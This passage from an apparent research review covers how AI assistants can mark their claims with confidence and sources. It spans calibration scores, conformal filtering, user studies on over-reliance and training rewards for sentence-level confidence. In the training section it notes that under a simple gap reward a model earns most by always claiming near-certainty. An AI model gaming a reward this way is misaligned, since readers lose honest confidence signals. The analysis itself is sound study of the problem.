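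ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share true|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence assigned to each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better.

Suppose two assistants make the same five claims. Assistant A varies its confidence, while assistant B says 80% every time.

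| Claim about the CUPRA Born or electric cars | True? | A's confidence | A's squared error | B's confidence | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usable battery is 60 kWh | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| It goes 328 km in warm weather | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Electric car sales passed 20 million in 2025 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| It is named after a district of Barcelona | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
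| It uses 20 kWh per 100 km in the cold | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

All three claims that A rated 0.9 are true, a gap of 0.1. One of the two claims it rated 0.6 is true, also a gap of 0.1. A's ECE is therefore 3/5 × 0.1 + 2/5 × 0.1 = 0.10, and its Brier score is 0.55 ÷ 5 = 0.11. Four of B's five claims are true, which matches the 80% it stated, so its ECE is 0, but its Brier score is 0.80 ÷ 5 = 0.16.

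B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reader choose which claim to check. The Brier score penalises this, but ECE doesn't. Like the attribution scores, neither gives extra weight to the claims an answer depends on.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to compare methods on 99 trivia questions. It also measures discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement here means the share of three extra answers that matched the first.

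| Model and method | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, confidence stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Flash, asked afterwards | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, confidence stated with the answer | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, asked afterwards | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

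Both models answered just over 90% of the questions correctly, so assigning 91% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.08. Two of the six rows have worse scores. The confidence ratings DeepSeek gave after answering tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but they were too low overall, averaging 78% when 91% of its answers were correct.

Agreement was the weakest method at telling right answers from wrong ones. For 4 of DeepSeek's 9 wrong answers and 2 of Sonnet's 8, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Averaging agreement with stated confidence did not reliably improve the results.

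With so few errors, the differences between the better methods could be chance. The good results for stated confidence also conflict with *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which reports that models' stated confidence is systematically uninformative, even though a useful signal exists inside them. Differences in the questions and in the wording of the request may explain part of the disagreement. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and the rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across the 80% confidence threshold.

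Claims in longer text were harder to assess. DeepSeek wrote 100 biographical claims and gave its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for the 83 claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. A reader is unlikely to treat 83% as a warning, although five false claims are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Dropping claims below a threshold

An assistant that knows its scores are unreliable can still use them to limit errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted a statistical technique called conformal prediction for this purpose. A developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and then:

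1. collects answers to n questions that represent what users will ask, splits them into claims and scores each claim, for example by agreement across samples
2. has people label each claim true or false
3. finds, for each answer, the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim
4. sorts the n cut-offs from low to high and picks the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up
5. removes every claim that scores below this threshold from new answers.

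Suppose α is 20% and nine test answers need cut-offs of 0, 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest cut-off, 0.65. This method works because a new answer also has a cut-off that would remove all its false claims, though nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, that cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case a threshold of 0.65 removes every false claim.

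In general, the chance that a filtered answer contains no false claim is at least 1 − α. If no two cut-offs are equal, it is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This holds even when the scores are poor, but the filter then has to remove many true claims.

The guarantee is an average over answers, so a filter with a 90% guarantee could be right 99% of the time about cars and 60% about law. It doesn't mean that each remaining claim is 90% likely to be true or that the answer still includes what the user needs. It also depends on accurate labels and on new questions resembling those used to calibrate the filter. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that a change in how users phrase their questions, or in the model that answers them, can break this last condition. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate the filter for a new model.

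Some later methods reduce the first problem. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to the prompt. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises a method by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

### Keeping a claim only with its premises

A filter applied to each claim separately can remove a premise and keep the conclusion that depends on it. With a threshold of 0.65, assistant A would drop its consumption figure. If it had scored "the range is 300 km" at 0.7, it would keep that claim, and the reader could no longer see where the range came from.

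In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) avoid this by having GPT-4o draw a dependency graph for each answer. Their filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps every claim that the first one follows from. If it dropped the consumption figure, it would also drop the range and the "yes".

They also set a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge. The filter tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it removes the claims whose risk is too high, then any claim that has lost a premise. Calibration works as before, except that an answer now fails if any remaining claim is false or doesn't follow.

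A claim is scored as riskier the less often it appears in five alternative answers. In one version, half of the score comes from the median risk of the claims derived from it, so a claim looks safer when the claims derived from it have low risk scores.

On competition mathematics problems, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality when it kept close to 80% of claims, and 85% when it kept nearly 90% of them. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its target under this standard because it removed a necessary step from many solutions.

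Filtered solutions were also a better starting point for a second attempt. GPT models originally got 28% of the problems wrong. When the researchers gave them filtered solutions to complete, with α set at 5%, errors fell to 10% with the new filter but only to 26% with the old one.

The method needs text with a clear logical structure. GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical. The filter also treats every premise as necessary, so it may delete a conclusion when one of two premises is removed, even if the other is enough to support it.

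### What the guarantee costs when answers need several searches

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied conformal filtering to systems that search up to three times, using what they find to decide what to look for next. They filtered claims separately, without a dependency graph. A claim's score is the highest value, over all retrieved documents, of

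similarity(question, document) × similarity(claim, document)

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of 60 questions, using half of each set to choose the threshold and half to test it. Without filtering, the documents supported every claim in 56% to 76% of answers. With a 95% target, 96% to 97% of answers passed, mainly because the filter had removed every claim from many of them, and an empty answer passes because it contains no unsupported claim.

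| Model and questions, 95% target | Answers that pass | Answers with anything left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 96% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 97% | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 97% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

A user who received one of the few remaining answers to Natural Questions would therefore have had a 28% chance of reading an unsupported claim, despite the 95% target.

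The small sample made the filter stricter. With 30 calibration answers, the position in step 4 is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so a single bad answer set the threshold at the highest of all 30 cut-offs. The score is also crude because similarity mostly reflects the subject. The incorrect claim "The car goes 328 km in the cold" is probably about as similar to the Green NCAP report as the correct "221 km".

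An assistant could mark claims that fall below the threshold as doubtful instead of deleting them. Readers would then keep the information, but the guarantee would cover only the unmarked claims.

### Words or numbers?

A percentage is easy to score and has one meaning. Words need defined ranges, because a term such as "likely" covers different ranges in intelligence reports and IPCC reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has models choose from ten phrases, and "likely" there covers only 60–70%.

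A precise number can imply more precision than the method has. If rewording the request moves confidence by 4 to 8 points, the difference between 83% and 87% is meaningless, and Meyer and colleagues warn that users may trust an exact figure too much. Using a colour that changes at 80% hides this instability but doesn't remove it. A phrase with a range, such as "likely (60–70%)", is about as exact as current methods justify, and readers understand it better than the phrase alone.

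For a cited claim, a description of which parts of it the source supports is more useful than a percentage. A doctor who reads "The guideline recommends the aspirin; the quote doesn't give the starting week" knows to look up the starting week, but "80% supported" doesn't identify what is missing.

### Why one mark is not enough

A single rating that combines citations and confidence, such as a green dot for "well supported", would hide differences that affect what a reader should do.

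| | A source states the claim | No source |
|---|---|---|
| The model is confident | Check that the source is reliable and applies to this case | Look for a source, since the model may be repeating a common error |
| The model is doubtful | Find out why, since the source may be outdated or other evidence may conflict with it | Don't rely on the claim |

Attribution measures only whether a claim matches its source, so an accurately cited claim can still be false. A model can also be highly confident in a claim without any evidence that the reader can inspect. If a model has just been given a brochure containing a wrong figure, it may cite the figure accurately and be confident in it because of the brochure, so adding the two signals would count the brochure twice. Some models look for a citation only after producing an answer, so a link doesn't show that the confidence came from the source.

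In the electric car answer, the manufacturer's brochure might well give 20 kWh per 100 km. A combined mark would be green if the citation counted for more and amber if the model's low confidence did, but neither colour would explain the problem. Two separate statements could explain it: "The brochure gives this figure for mild weather. It is unlikely (10–20%) to hold at 0 °C."

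## Do readers judge answers better when claims are marked?

A note that the consumption figure is for mild weather helps the driver only if she notices it, understands it and looks for a winter figure. Since 2023, researchers have tested many kinds of marks on readers, from red highlighting on single words to a single percentage for a whole answer. Some marks helped people catch errors, some made errors more convincing, and some changed people's confidence without improving their decisions.

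### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers usually measure both by showing people an AI's answers to a set of questions, including some wrong ones, and recording how often each person's final answer matches the AI's. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) used this method, as did the study of medical questions described below. The other experiments recorded different outcomes, such as whether people made the right choice, how they rated an answer or how heavily they edited a draft.

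The overall rate of agreement says little without the accuracy of people's final answers. Let R be the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and W the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If the questions are yes-or-no and half of the AI's answers are wrong, then

agreement = (R + W) ÷ 2

accuracy = (R + 1 − W) ÷ 2

Suppose half of an assistant's answers are right, and readers accept 70% of the right answers (R) and 50% of the wrong ones (W). They then agree with the assistant 60% of the time and judge its answers correctly 60% of the time. If marking claims raises R to 90%, agreement and accuracy both rise to 70%. If it raises W to 70% instead, agreement still rises to 70%, but accuracy falls to 50%.

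Researchers also record clicks on sources, time spent, and ratings of trust and confidence. These measures are weaker evidence, because someone can distrust an assistant and still accept its answer when they have no better one.

### Red figures in a car search

The clearest case of marking helping readers comes from one of the earliest studies, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Participants chose between two SUVs for a delivery firm. The right choice was the one with more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length.

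In a first experiment, 90 people compared cars using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Both groups did well on routine comparisons. The last comparison involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. Only 47% of the people using the AI tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, so the people the AI misled apparently hadn't noticed.

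The second experiment tested a remedy with 120 people. It used GPT-3, an even older model, because it disclosed its token probabilities. The tool coloured a measurement red if GPT-3 had given it a probability of 50% or less. For a number such as "47.2", it used the probability of "47". One group saw these measurements in red and the rest in green, another saw only the red, and a third saw plain text.

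On the hard comparison, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people who requested the whole comparison in their first query, 15 of the 31 who saw coloured figures sent a meaningful follow-up on the hard comparison, compared with 5 of 24 on the easier one before it. With plain text, 2 of 19 did so on each comparison.

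More than 40% of the people who had the warnings still picked the wrong car, even though conditions were very favourable for marking. The researchers had supplied GPT-3 with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. Red therefore tended to fall on the errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure within seconds. There was also little filler to distract people. The ratio requires both measurements of both cars, so the answer depended on nearly every figure the tool could colour.

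*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that highlighting the parts of AI-written code that programmers were likely to edit helped them, but highlighting the tokens to which the model gave a low probability did not. This is probably because a token can have a low probability when several others would work equally well, as with a variable name. The SUV tool mostly avoided this problem by colouring only measurements, where changing the number usually changes the claim.

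### Should marks go on words, arguments or whole answers?

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared marks at three levels of detail. They recruited 192 people in the United States, mostly graduates and none in medical jobs, and gave them eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. Each question came with a one- or two-paragraph answer from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open the answer's links or search Google in a panel beside it.

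All four groups of 48 people read the same text. One group saw no marks, and the others saw one of these:

- **Whole answer:** a red bar with a percentage, such as "Uncertainty: 87%", which was the model's own estimate.
- **Argument:** a diagram with the central claim in one box, linked to boxes for the sub-arguments that support or attack it. Each box had its own uncertainty percentage, again from the model.
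- **Words:** a red background behind each word, darker the less probable the model had found it. Readers could hover over a word to see the figure, or raise a threshold so that only the most doubtful words stayed red.

The diagram comes closer than any other mark in these experiments to showing which claims the conclusion depends on, because it separates the conclusion from the reasons for and against it. But it doesn't show whether the conclusion would still hold without a particular reason, or whether two reasons work only together.

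The first three rows of the table are the researchers' estimates. The last two follow from the first two rows and the formulas above.

| | No marks | Whole answer | Argument diagram | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer is correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
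| Right AI answers accepted (R) | 83.1% | 77.4% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (W) | 51.7% | 54.0% | 52.3% | 58.2% |

No kind of mark improved accuracy. The small differences in that row could all be chance.

Marking words made people agree with the AI more often, but by less than half an answer per person over eight questions, and the increase only just reached statistical significance. It seems to have applied to right and wrong answers alike, so their accuracy did not change. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people. If a few words are red, the rest of the paragraph may seem to have been checked. Some participants said the colours showed them what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

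People who saw the argument diagram opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without marks, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74.3% against 67.5%). Yet they agreed with it no more than the unmarked group did, and they were less sure of their own answers. The researchers explain that people checked the answer by weighing the diagram's boxes against each other instead of consulting outside sources. One participant hadn't verified the answers because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

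People shown the diagram were about as accurate as those who clicked more, so on these questions it may have saved them work without doing harm. Checking was hard for people without medical training, and one participant who reported careful web searches got only half the answers right. A mark that keeps people from clicking is more likely to do harm when one click to a source would settle the matter.

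The diagram could miss a faulty step from the reasons to the conclusion, because its percentages show how doubtful each reason is. In one of the questions, GPT-4o mini was asked whether spironolactone is approved in the United States for treating acne, and it wrongly said yes. Its reasons were that the drug lowers the hormones that contribute to acne and that clinical evidence supports it. Those reasons concern whether the drug works, but a drug can work for a use that regulators haven't approved. The answer's list of sources contained a better clue, because one title was "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", and "off-label" means outside the approved uses.

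The marks were of mixed quality. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not choose answers for the accuracy of their uncertainty scores, because current models often produce poor scores. A wrong answer about when a drug called dupilumab gained approval had an uncertainty of 87%, while a wrong answer about the side effects of a contraceptive had 42%. Taken literally, 87% uncertainty about a "no" should lead the reader to answer "yes". But the percentage appeared below two paragraphs of confident argument for "no", and participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its figures.

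The three displays differed in appearance as well as level of detail, and the word marks used a different method of estimating uncertainty. The experiment can't show whether people checked less because the diagram laid out an argument or because it looked thorough. A diagram with the same boxes but no percentages would have helped separate these explanations.

### What readers think a confidence label means

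A percentage that confuses graduates may confuse other users more. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about confidence labels on chatbot answers. All eight wanted the labels but disagreed about what one would mean. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was correct, while others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate or that 85% came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

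If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, a user with a lot at stake should still check it, but if 85% means the AI has already verified everything, she doesn't need to.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users, by far the largest of those described here. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one answer, about looking after a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the designs had an error in the answer. In the physics example, the wrong version multiplied force by mass, giving an acceleration of 8 instead of 2. The screenshot showed no indicator or one of five:

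- the words "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same words in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", or a sentence expressing doubt.

The researchers marked answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. People still rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers slightly higher, at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence answers. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence labels affected people's ratings as much as the answers' actual accuracy did.

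The type of indicator made even less difference. Readers initially trusted screenshots with plain confidence labels or source icons slightly more than screenshots with percentages, but ratings often did not differ from those for screenshots with no indicator. After readers learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no detectable effect on their trust, and the gap in trust between right and wrong answers became very large.

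These results are participants' impressions of a static picture. Participants had no decision to make, and they couldn't click on a source or ask a follow-up question, which is how the red figures helped the people comparing SUVs. The experiment also marked whole answers rather than individual claims. One interviewee proposed something closer to claim-level marking: the assistant would bold the doubtful parts and ask the user to fact-check them.

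### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources let readers check an answer rather than interpret a number. The experiment by Kim and colleagues tested both sources and explanations with 308 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers in advance with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong, and every answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither.

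The experiment used questions that most people get wrong unaided, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. That is why people in the "neither" row below accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones. The last two columns show how often people would be correct if the assistant were right on half of the questions, as in the experiment, or on 90% of them. The 90% column assumes that people would treat each answer as they did in the experiment.

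| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People correct, assistant right 50% of the time | People correct, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, much as longer explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and rely less on wrong ones, as a good mark should.

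The best design still depends on how often the assistant is right. Adding an explanation to sources raises readers' accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the answer is right and lowers it by 8.7 when the answer is wrong, so it improves accuracy overall once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. The design that does best in experiments where half the answers are wrong can therefore differ from the one that would give users of a modern assistant the most correct answers.

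Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did click, they still accepted nearly two thirds of Theta's wrong answers. They answered correctly on 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2% when links were present but they didn't click. More careful people may click more, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. Theta's sources were also real and mostly accurate, which a user can't count on.

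Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. On the question about Brazil, Theta answered "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Theta's answer depended on the two population figures, and because the explanation included them, a reader could do the division and reject the answer. The evidence is limited because only three of the twelve wrong explanations had such a contradiction. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, and those three questions may have been easier in other ways too.

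Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. Without such highlighting, most readers of these three answers accepted a conclusion that the text disproved.

### More caution, but no more editing

Researchers are used to checking claims against papers, so detailed marks might suit them better than they suit the public. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool for researchers. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits a set of papers into claims with their evidence, does the same to a chatbot's answer, and matches the two lists. A panel beside the answer shows the relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out. Clicking a claim in the answer brings up its match. Marking omissions is unusual, as most marks can only describe what an answer contains.

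In the experiment, 26 NASA researchers each improved two AI-written drafts of about 300 words about four papers on missions to Mars. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. The researchers could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other. In the ordinary interface, clicking on a sentence of the chatbot's answer showed the source passage.

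PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't edit the drafts any more heavily. The researchers measured reliance by comparing each draft with the edited version, after removing common words such as "the":

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

An unedited draft scores 1. The average score was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were about equally confident in their final texts with either interface, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

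A high score on this measure doesn't necessarily indicate over-reliance. Someone who checks every claim in a draft, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the highest possible reliance score. The measure also counts how many words people changed and ignores whether the changes made the text more accurate. In addition, the marks were on the chatbot's answers, while participants edited separate, unmarked drafts. A participant who learned from a red card that the chatbot had left something out still had to work out whether the draft left it out too.

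Limited time and a slow tool may also have kept people from acting on their doubts. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process a new question, although it answered a set of prepared ones immediately. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because these delays had kept them from engaging with the tool.

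### Faster checking, more missed errors

Some marks make checking quicker by showing where a claim came from. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, a method in which a model repeats the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlights the places in its answer that use them. For example, if a mathematics problem states that b = c = d = 0, the model highlights that statement and the step where it substitutes the zeros. A reader can then quickly see whether the answer has used the facts in the question.

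In a test of whether highlighting helps, 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. The answers came from five 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, and had at most two minutes for each.

| | Plain answers | Highlighted answers |
|---|---|---|
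| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers that students judged right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students judged wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students were about a quarter faster with highlights. They also recognised slightly more of the right answers, though individual scores varied so much that this gain may be due to chance. The larger change was an increase in over-reliance. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without.

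The highlights are a kind of attribution. They show that a step used a fact from the question, but not that it used the fact correctly. A model can take the right numbers from a problem and add them when it should subtract, and every number will still be highlighted. Readers apparently took the highlights as a sign that the answer was well founded.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, and they estimate that highlights would improve students' judgements overall. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right. At the rates in the table, people would reject 140 right answers with highlights instead of 191 without them, but would accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. In total, they would make 185 mistakes instead of 219, so highlights help if all mistakes are equally bad. They do harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as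 rejecting a right one. Someone who rejects a right answer may lose a few minutes checking it again, whereas a driver who accepts a wrong "yes" could be stranded in the cold.

### Why the results conflict

A mark can make people more or less likely to accept any answer, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how each addition changed acceptance, in percentage points. The figures for Villavicencio and colleagues come from the calculation above.

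| Addition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sources without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Explanation without sources (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Red words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | +4.7 | +6.5 |
| Argument diagram (Villavicencio and colleagues) | −1.6 | +0.6 |
| Highlighted facts (Nguyen and colleagues) | +5.7 | +17.4 |

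Only sources moved the two columns in the desired directions. Red words, highlighted facts and explanations raised both. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that found the opposite effect: highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

Much of the difference comes from the quality of the marks. Readers can't use marks to tell right answers from wrong ones unless the marks track correctness. In the SUV search, the researchers made sure that the figures marked in red were mostly real errors. But the highlighted facts don't indicate whether an answer is correct, Warren and colleagues assigned their confidence labels without regard to the truth, and the percentages from GPT-4o mini were unreliable. These experiments don't show that people ignore good marks, since few participants saw any.

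The tasks also differed. People comparing SUVs needed only a few numbers and knew how to combine them, so when they saw a red number, they knew exactly what to look up again. The medical answers were paragraphs of plausible reasons, and a participant who noticed a red word or a doubtful box still had to work out whether the "yes" or "no" depended on it. Marking the claims an answer depends on should help most with answers like these, but nobody has yet shown that it helps there.

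Checking also takes effort. For the SUVs, it took one more query to the same tool, which then gave the correct figure. For the medical questions, it meant reading websites on an unfamiliar subject, and for the NASA researchers, it meant returning to long technical papers under time pressure. Marks changed decisions when acting on them was quick and likely to succeed. This suggests that an assistant should put what readers need to check a claim beside its mark, such as the winter test result beside the consumption figure. The interviewees also preferred short extracts from the source to bare links.

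### What nobody has tested

None of the studies reviewed here tested marks that accurately showed both which claims an answer depends on and how well each is supported. The argument diagram showed reasons and uncertainty together, but its uncertainty scores were poor and it didn't identify which reasons were essential to the conclusion. The SUV tool marked support fairly accurately, and the answers happened to depend on the figures it marked, but they contained hardly any filler that the marks could separate from those figures.

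A direct test could give people the same answers in four versions: unmarked, marked for support, marked for dependence, and marked for both. The answers would need to include both filler and claims the answer depends on, with errors in both kinds. The researchers would have to know how often the marks were right, and let people check any claim, with each check taking a realistic amount of time. They could then see whether people spent their effort on the claims the answer depends on, and whether R rose and W fell.

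These experiments also lasted minutes or, at most, a single session. Over several weeks, a regular user of an assistant might learn which marks to believe, or might stop noticing them, as people do with warnings that are usually false. The researchers also chose the questions. Someone deciding whether to drive 270 km tonight has more reason to read a mark than someone paid a few dollars to answer a survey, but she may also want the answer to be "yes".

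## How could a model be trained to mark its claims?

Training search agents to give correct answers did not improve their citations, so a model will probably learn to mark its claims well only if its training rewards the marks themselves. Researchers have already built such rewards for marking how well a claim is supported. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on stated confidence the leading way to get more reliable responses, because models state their confidence poorly without it. Nobody appears to have built a reward for marking which claims an answer depends on, but the existing rewards suggest how one could work.

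### A score after every sentence

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to follow each sentence with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be correct. One version of the training works like this:

1. The model answers a question, such as what it can say about a disease, and scores each sentence as it writes.
2. A fact-checker, which is a language model supplied with search results, rates the accuracy of each sentence from 0 to 10.
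3. A program divides both numbers by 10 and calculates a reward.
4. Training makes answers with an above-average reward more likely.

Apart from a constant factor, the reward for a sentence is

reward = 1 + [f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)] ÷ R

where c is the model's stated confidence, f is the fact-checker's rating and R sets the scale. An answer's reward is the average over its sentences.

Suppose 70% of claims of a certain kind are true, and the fact-checker rates true claims 1 and false claims 0. The table compares the average value of the bracket at different stated confidences with the average under a simpler rule, which subtracts the gap between c and f.

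| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule | −0.69 | −0.63 | **−0.61** | −0.64 | −0.76 | −1.39 |
| Simple gap | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.34 | **−0.30** |

The logarithmic rule gives the highest average reward when the model's stated confidence, c, is 0.7, where the slope of that reward, 0.7 ÷ c − 0.3 ÷ (1 − c), is zero. Under the simple gap rule, the model earns the most by claiming near-certainty every time.

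In tests, the logarithmic reward gave a calibration error of 0.025 and the gap rule 0.108. The gap rule did better than the example suggests, probably because the fact-checker also gives partial ratings. If it rates a sentence 7 out of 10 every time, both rules reward a score of 7 most.

A second version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentences, but the scores in the preferred text are the fact-checker's ratings, while those in the other are random wrong numbers.

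The table shows how well Llama 3's scores matched the accuracy of finished biographies from a dataset it had not trained on. Correlation here measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| LUQ (agreement across several answers) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| LoVEC, imitating good examples only | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
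| LoVEC, logarithmic reward | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| LoVEC, preference pairs | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

LUQ, the strongest earlier method, ranked the sentences almost as well as the trained models did. Training mainly made the scores match the facts more closely, and it made scoring about 20 times faster because the model no longer had to write extra answers. Averaging LUQ's scores with the trained models' scores raised the correlation by about 0.05, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

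The whole project took about 1,500 hours of computing on A100 chips. GPT-4o rated the sentences for the preference pairs, but it was too expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so a frozen copy of the small model rated sentences during that stage.

The model can still give a false claim a high score. In an answer about *Daubert*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence, the model gave 8 out of 10 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now assesses expert evidence. Three sentences later, it gave 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge is the gatekeeper.

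### Putting the doubt into words

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express doubt in the text of their answers. They had GPT-4o split answers into claims, check them, and rewrite some of the false ones as admissions such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." They first trained the models to imitate the rewritten answers, then trained them on preference pairs in which the better answer expressed doubt about false claims and the worse one about true claims.

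In biographies by Mistral 7B, the average number of false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5, while the number of true ones fell from 17.7 to 12.3. Yang and colleagues counted a doubt as justified if the model got the fact wrong when asked about it directly. 81% of the doubts in biographies were justified, but only 55% of those in answers on a wider range of topics.

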